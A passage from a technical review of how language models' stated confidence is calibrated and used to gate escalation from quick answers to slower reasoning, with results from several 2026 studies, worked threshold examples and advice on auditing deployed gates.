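Unlike rescaling, training improved how the model's answers were ranked by confidence as well as its average confidence. The near-perfect ECE on HotpotQA may partly reflect the experiment's design, since a model can often detect whether the supplied text contains the answer. On the other questions, an ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

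The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty that accompanied it. When the researchers told the trained model to skip that discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its average output fell from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The trained model without the discussion would suit a gate that has to judge quick answers.

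Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. This improves the choice among answers the model has already generated, but it doesn't show that the model can correctly decide when to generate more, search or reason for longer.

Some later methods train the decision to abstain directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the prompt specifies a confidence target and the model learns to abstain when it can't meet that target. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for answering from retrieved text, samples several responses to each question and rewards abstention more when the attempted answers are mostly wrong. If every response abstains, the method's default settings give them all the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that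 question. Both methods train the model to choose between answering and abstaining rather than to report a confidence number, but neither lets it choose a slow strategy instead.

### Fidelity to the model and calibration to the truth

Ordinary calibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, while faithful calibration compares it with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, usually agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence can therefore be faithful even when the answer is wrong. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" every time and states 99% confidence, that figure matches its internal confidence. If it answers "Canberra" in seven samples out of ten and states 99%, the figure is unfaithful, even though the answer is right.

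Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train mainly for the first. The model writes several responses to a question and gives a confidence for each sentence. The researchers then calculate $F$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the internal estimate. The model also predicts this share, as $\hat{F}$, and the accuracy of its prediction is

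$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2.$$

Training reinforces each response according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. For responses that are more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of that excess by $1 + Z$. Suppose two responses are each 0.10 above average, with $F = 0.8$. If the model predicts 0.8 for the first, $Z$ is 1 and the excess becomes 0.20. If it predicts 0.3 for the second, $Z$ is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.175. The model learns more from good responses when it predicts their scores accurately. The reward also has smaller parts for correct answers, ordinary calibration and format.

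The researchers trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested it on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier score measures the gap between the internal estimate and whether the answer was right, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
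| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The paper reports gains in faithfulness of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% is for Qwen, which improved from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama gained about 9%, but its Brier score was worse than without the multiplier, so its reports became more faithful while its internal confidence became a poorer guide to the truth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had a faithfulness of only 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve it, but a good Brier score of 0.15, partly because it was right 78% of the time.

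A faithful confidence report could give a gate, from one response, roughly the information that would otherwise take many samples. But like agreement among samples, it would be misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training may help models abstain more reliably, but their experiments measure how well models report and predict their confidence, not how models act on it.

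## Using confidence to decide when to spend more effort

Once a model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy, a developer can use a gate to choose between fast and slow strategies. The simplest gate has four steps:

1. The model makes a quick attempt at the question.
2. The software reads the model's confidence in that attempt, for example from token probabilities or a stated number.
3. The software compares the confidence with a threshold, which the developer has fitted on questions with known answers.
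4. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the software commits to the quick answer. If not, it escalates the question to a slow strategy.

Some gates also use an estimate made in advance, or repeat the last three steps after each new attempt. Because the software makes the choice, a gate can help a model that doesn't act on its own confidence, as long as that confidence predicts its accuracy.

### Setting the threshold

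Under the decision rule, a quick answer is good enough when $p_{\text{fast}} \geq p_{\text{slow}} - c/(V+L)$. The developer finds the confidence at which this holds by running both strategies on labelled questions like those the system will face. In this invented example with 200 questions, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and using the slow strategy subtracts 0.10.

| Confidence in quick answer | Questions | Quick answers correct | Slow answers correct | Net gain from escalating, per question |
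|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 100 | 90% | 92% | −0.08 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 50 | 74% | 88% | +0.04 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 30 | 50% | 80% | +0.20 |
| Below 0.60 | 20 | 30% | 35% | −0.05 |

Always answering quickly gives an average payoff of 0.740, and always using the slow strategy gives 0.735. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 do better, giving 0.765 and 0.775 respectively. Consistent overconfidence does no harm here because the developer relies on the measured accuracy at each confidence level, not on the confidence itself.

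The best threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer also lost 5 points, $V+L$ would be 6, and escalating even the most confident group would gain 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 per question.

In the lowest group, the quick answers are poor, but the slow strategy got only one more right out of 20. A second threshold that exempted this group from escalation would raise the average payoff to 0.780. But the developer would need to test more questions to know whether the slow strategy's benefit is that small.

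In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this rule. If a scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, the best gate triggers reasoning exactly when the expected improvement in the score exceeds the expected cost of the reasoning. The proof doesn't show that their own models' fixed threshold of 0.90 is the best.

A developer may instead want to limit errors among the answers that skip the slow strategy. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) does this with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and calculates an upper bound on the error rate of the answers that pass. If the bound is below the target, it tries a slightly looser threshold, and it stops at the first threshold whose bound is too high. The last threshold to meet the target has a 95% probability of keeping this error rate within the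 target on similar new questions.

A strict error-rate target needs many labelled questions. If the true error rate were $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent answers would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. The test can pass only if this chance is at most 0.05, which takes at least 59 error-free answers for a target of 5% and 299 for a target of 1%. Variants of the same question count as one, since their answers tend to be right or wrong together.

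### Ratings before and after each attempt

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested whether a gate could make better use of a model's confidence than the model does. Nine models each attempted 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before each attempt, the model rated from 0 to 1 how well it felt it knew the solution, without working anything out. Afterwards, it rated its confidence in its answer. In most models, accuracy rose with both ratings, and the second usually predicted accuracy better.

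Across the nine models, the amount of reasoning had no consistent relationship to the confidence ratings. Several open models wrote more when they were more confident, while Anthropic's models often wrote less, which is usually consistent with the decision rule. The finding that models don't act on their confidence therefore applies better to the group as a whole than to Claude, which the researchers went on to use.

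They used the 100 problems to fit a small classifier that predicted from the two ratings whether an answer was right. The gate accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer if the prediction was favourable enough and otherwise had the model try again. Each new attempt included the earlier answers, their ratings and the model's reasons for doubt. They left out the model's earlier reasoning because it might have led the model to repeat a mistake.

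When there were several attempts, a fresh session of the model chose one without seeing the ratings. Ratings varied much less between attempts at the same problem than between problems (a typical standard deviation of 0.048 versus 0.270), so they were little help in choosing the best attempt.

The researchers tested the gate on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks and compared it with other ways of using extra computation.

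| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Model continues the same reasoning for longer | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, separate scoring model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
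| Gate with both ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The gate was the most accurate method and used little more than half as much compute as always making four attempts. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert science questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming and from 36.1% to 41.1% on problems with images. It rose by 19.6 points on the hardest programming problems but fell by 0.7 points on the easiest.

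The gate cost $0.49 more per question than a single attempt and raised accuracy by 8.6 points, so each additional correct answer cost about $5.70. Criticism and revision cost about $4 per additional correct answer. Switching from criticism and revision to the gate cost about $7.30 for each further correct answer, so the gate is the better choice only when a correct answer is worth more than that.

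The experiment gives only weak evidence that the ratings, and not the extra attempts, produced the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers tested variants of the gate on 100 questions. The full gate answered 47.0% correctly, with a 95% interval from 37% to 57%. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, gave 45.7%. Using only the rating after each attempt gave 45.0%, and using only the one before gave 42.0%. These differences are all well within the margin of error.

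There is better evidence that the ratings helped decide when to stop. When the gate stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random.

The improvement came from questions where the model was less confident at first. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low-confidence group and from 36% to 55% in the middle group. In the high-confidence group it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. A third of the first answers in that group were wrong, but the gate allowed far fewer extra attempts there than in the other two groups.

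Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one of the nine models to pass all six of the researchers' diagnostic tests. The tests required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15 for each of the rating before, the rating after and the classifier's combination of both. Sonnet probably had an advantage on the ECE tests because its 58% accuracy on the 100 problems, the highest of any model, left less room for overconfidence.

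A model that fails a test may still be suitable for a gate. GPT-OSS's ratings after an attempt had an AUROC of 0.87, higher than Sonnet's 0.745, but an ECE of 0.41, which the classifier reduced to 0.06. The researchers ran the full benchmarks only with Sonnet, so it is unclear how much the gate would help other models.

### When confidence doesn't help

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested gates on decisions in the video game Doom. Small, fast models chose a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and a larger model that reasoned before choosing could take over. Bailo compared the models' choices with those of a rule-based program on 600 questions. The table shows the results when the larger model answered the 30% of questions on which each fast model was least confident.

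| Fast model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after deferring 30% | Difference from deferring a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The fast models that were most accurate on their own benefited least from the gate. Their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random. Across nine models tested with the options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the advantage over random deferral was 0.87.

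A developer should expect a smaller gain than the rise from 0.56 to 0.75, because Bailo chose the best model and the deferral rate on the same questions he used to measure the result. When he chose them on half of the games and measured the result on the rest, the advantage over random deferral was 0.13. When the options were in random order, the advantage fell to 0.08 and the combined system was less accurate than the larger model alone, though the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

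The slow strategy also has to avoid the fast model's mistakes. The fast models chose to collect items too often. Without reasoning, the larger model had the same bias, and the advantage of Laya's base version over random deferral fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

These tests let the larger model take as long as it needed. In 33 live games, some with the gate and some without, no player reached the exit. With the main version of the gate, the larger model often took so long that its plan was based on an outdated view of the game. It also mistook ordinary closed doors for locked ones, because the game description didn't distinguish them. When Bailo kept the gate but replaced the larger model with a fixed command to explore, the player covered just as much of the map but died more often. With only three games per version, the difference in deaths could be due to chance.

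### Doubt and the benefit of reasoning

StartLux-Decision and ThinkJev use one model for both strategies. The model chooses among fixed options, and its token probabilities serve as the measure of confidence. If the highest probability is too low, the model reasons in writing and the software reads the probabilities again. The table compares their results with models of 27 billion parameters.

| | StartLux-Decision | ThinkJev |
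|---|---|---|
| Model | Specially trained for decisions | Qwen3.5, with no further training |
| Test | 7,800 generated decisions, many involving calculation | 8,359 decisions, from routing messages to chess |
| Threshold | Fixed at 0.90 | Fitted on labelled questions |
| Share escalated | 61% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy with no reasoning | About 72% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy with the gate | About 94% | 81.6% |

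The accuracies aren't directly comparable because the questions differ. Both gates escalated about three-fifths of the decisions on these tests, but each escalated fewer than a third on another benchmark, so the share escalated depends heavily on the questions.

StartLux-Decision answered 39% of the questions directly and got 96% of them right. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 answers and changing 94 from right to wrong. The final probabilities weight the first estimate at 25% and the estimate after reasoning at 75%.

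Training for quick decisions initially damaged the model's slow strategy. The 9-billion-parameter version kept writing until it reached the length limit on about 70% of the questions it had to reason about. Zhuang and colleagues first trained it on examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for improving its probabilities and penalised very long reasoning. The second stage raised the share of reasoning that finished within the limit from 45.9% to 93.9%.

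ThinkJev nearly matched the 82.7% accuracy of always reasoning but still used 81% of the reasoning tokens. Ding and colleagues had aimed to escalate at most half of decisions while staying within 1.5 points of that accuracy. All four models they tested met the accuracy target, but none met the escalation limit.

The gate escalated too many questions because reasoning does not always help when the quick answer is in doubt. ThinkJev escalated almost all the date comparisons, and reasoning raised accuracy on them from 35.5% to 99.0%. It also escalated 97.8% of the chess puzzles, but there accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. A perfect gate would have escalated only the 24% of decisions where the quick answer was wrong and the slow one was right.

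A model's own judgement of whether it can make a decision at a glance may be a better signal of when to spend more effort. Ding and colleagues asked each model for this judgement. For Qwen3.5-27B, it predicted errors in the quick answer less well than the model's confidence did (an AUROC of 0.705 against 0.803). But for that model and two of the other three, it was better than confidence at identifying decisions on which reasoning would help. They suggest training a gate to predict that benefit directly, which would require labelled results from both strategies.

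ThinkJev's error guarantee also limited how often the model could answer directly. With a target error rate of 5%, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of the decisions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%. The 9-billion-parameter version couldn't answer any directly, because none of its thresholds passed the test. Direct answers could still save a lot of time. With a 4-billion-parameter model, processing the question and reading a quick answer took about 0.15 seconds, while reasoning took a median of 30.3 seconds.

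### Models that choose their own mode

A developer can also train the model itself to choose a strategy, without an external gate. Kassenaar and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to select one of three modes for math problems with its first output token. On MATH500, the training lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and shortened the average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811.

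In training, a correct answer earned up to 1.3 points in the quickest mode and up to 1.2 with brief reasoning, with fewer points for longer responses in both modes. A correct answer after long reasoning always earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned 0 in every mode. The researchers also marked a response wrong if it exceeded 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the brief mode.

This reward includes a threshold, although the model never states its confidence. A correct quick answer of 256 tokens earned 1.25, so quick answering has the higher expected reward when

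$$1.25\,p_{\text{fast}} > p_{\text{slow}}.$$

If the quick mode has a 75% chance of being right and the long mode a 90% chance, the expected rewards are about 0.94 and 0.90. Training then favours the quick mode even though it is 15 percentage points less accurate. A developer who needed higher accuracy would have to change the reward and retrain the model, whereas with a gate they could raise the threshold.

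Training can also lead the model to use the same mode for everything. If one mode earns slightly more reward at first, the model chooses it more often and has less chance to learn when the others are useful. Kassenaar and colleagues countered this by making the model try every mode early in training, then adjusting the rewards to keep all three in use. In an earlier experiment with number puzzles of similar difficulty, a two-mode version ended up using only one.

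The trained model does not need a separate quick attempt, but it has to choose a mode before it has an answer to assess, whereas a gate can use evidence from the attempt. Training a model to decide when to search involves a similar trade-off, and AdaSearch remained overconfident about what it could answer from memory.

### Checking the gate after deployment

A threshold can stop working when the questions, the model or the slow strategy changes. Ding and colleagues don't expect theirs to transfer between domains and recommend fitting thresholds on labelled questions from the system's own domain. A change in the share of escalated questions is an early warning, though it doesn't show whether the gate is doing worse. On JevBench, an outside set of 231 decisions, ThinkJev's gate escalated only 29.4% of the decisions with the same threshold, and its accuracy was within a point of the accuracy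 from always reasoning.

The developer should measure accuracy separately for quick and slow answers, because a good average can hide a poor result for one of them. For example, if 90% of accepted answers are quick ones with a 3% error rate and 10% are slow ones with a 23% error rate, the overall error rate is only 5%. Zhuang and colleagues found this problem in difficult decisions in Chinese. With a threshold fitted in the usual way to keep errors below 5%, more than 27% of the accepted answers that the 4-billion-parameter model gave after reasoning were wrong.

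The slow strategy's average accuracy on all questions can also be misleading, because a gate sends it only selected questions. Zhuang and colleagues reanalysed Bailo's records and found that the larger model's accuracy on deferred questions differed from its overall accuracy by an average of 8.3 points.

Picking the highest-scoring of several slow attempts creates another problem, because it favours answers that the model has overrated. When the 9-billion-parameter StartLux-Decision model scored individual answers, 92% of those with scores between 80% and 90% were right. When the software picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, only 78% of the chosen answers in that range were right. The developer therefore has to check how often the whole system's final answers are right at a given score, and check again if the number of attempts changes.

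### Confident errors

A gate based only on confidence can't escalate a wrong answer at 0.97 without also escalating a right answer at 0.97. If a model is equally confident in many right and wrong answers, neither a new threshold nor recalibration can separate them.

On the 7,800 decisions, StartLux-Decision's 27-billion-parameter model made about 120 errors among the answers it gave directly, roughly a quarter of all the errors that remained after gating. The problem was worse for the 4-billion-parameter version on questions resembling its training data. With an error limit of 5%, the system could accept only 2% of its answers, because so many of its most confident quick answers were wrong. When it accepted only answers given after reasoning, it could accept 23%.

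Normal use may not reveal these errors. If people check only the escalated questions, they never find out whether the other answers were right. Checking a small random sample of the committed answers, whatever their confidence, avoids this problem.

Suppose a system commits to 10,000 quick answers, 4% of them wrong, and the developer audits a random 200. The audit will find about 8 errors, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate but leaves about 392 uncorrected. The sample is also too small to show that the rate is below 5%, because 8 errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 7%. Confirming a rate below 5% would take more than 1,000 audited answers. The developer can then use the audited questions to help refit the threshold, especially if the slow strategy is also run on them.

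To correct most of the confident errors, the system needs to check every committed answer in a way that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It could run a program's tests, redo a calculation or look up a fact in a trusted database. Suppose such a check catches 80% of the 400 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,600 correct answers. The slow strategy then has to handle 800 more questions (320 errors and 480 correct answers), but only 80 errors remain undetected.

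A second model isn't necessarily a good check. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one of four attempts was right on 60.5% of the questions, but the attempt chosen by the separate scoring model was right on only 49.8%. A checker trained on similar text may also share the first model's mistakes. If both models associate Australia's capital with Sydney, the second will approve the first one's wrong answer, but checking it against a reliable list of capitals would reveal the error.
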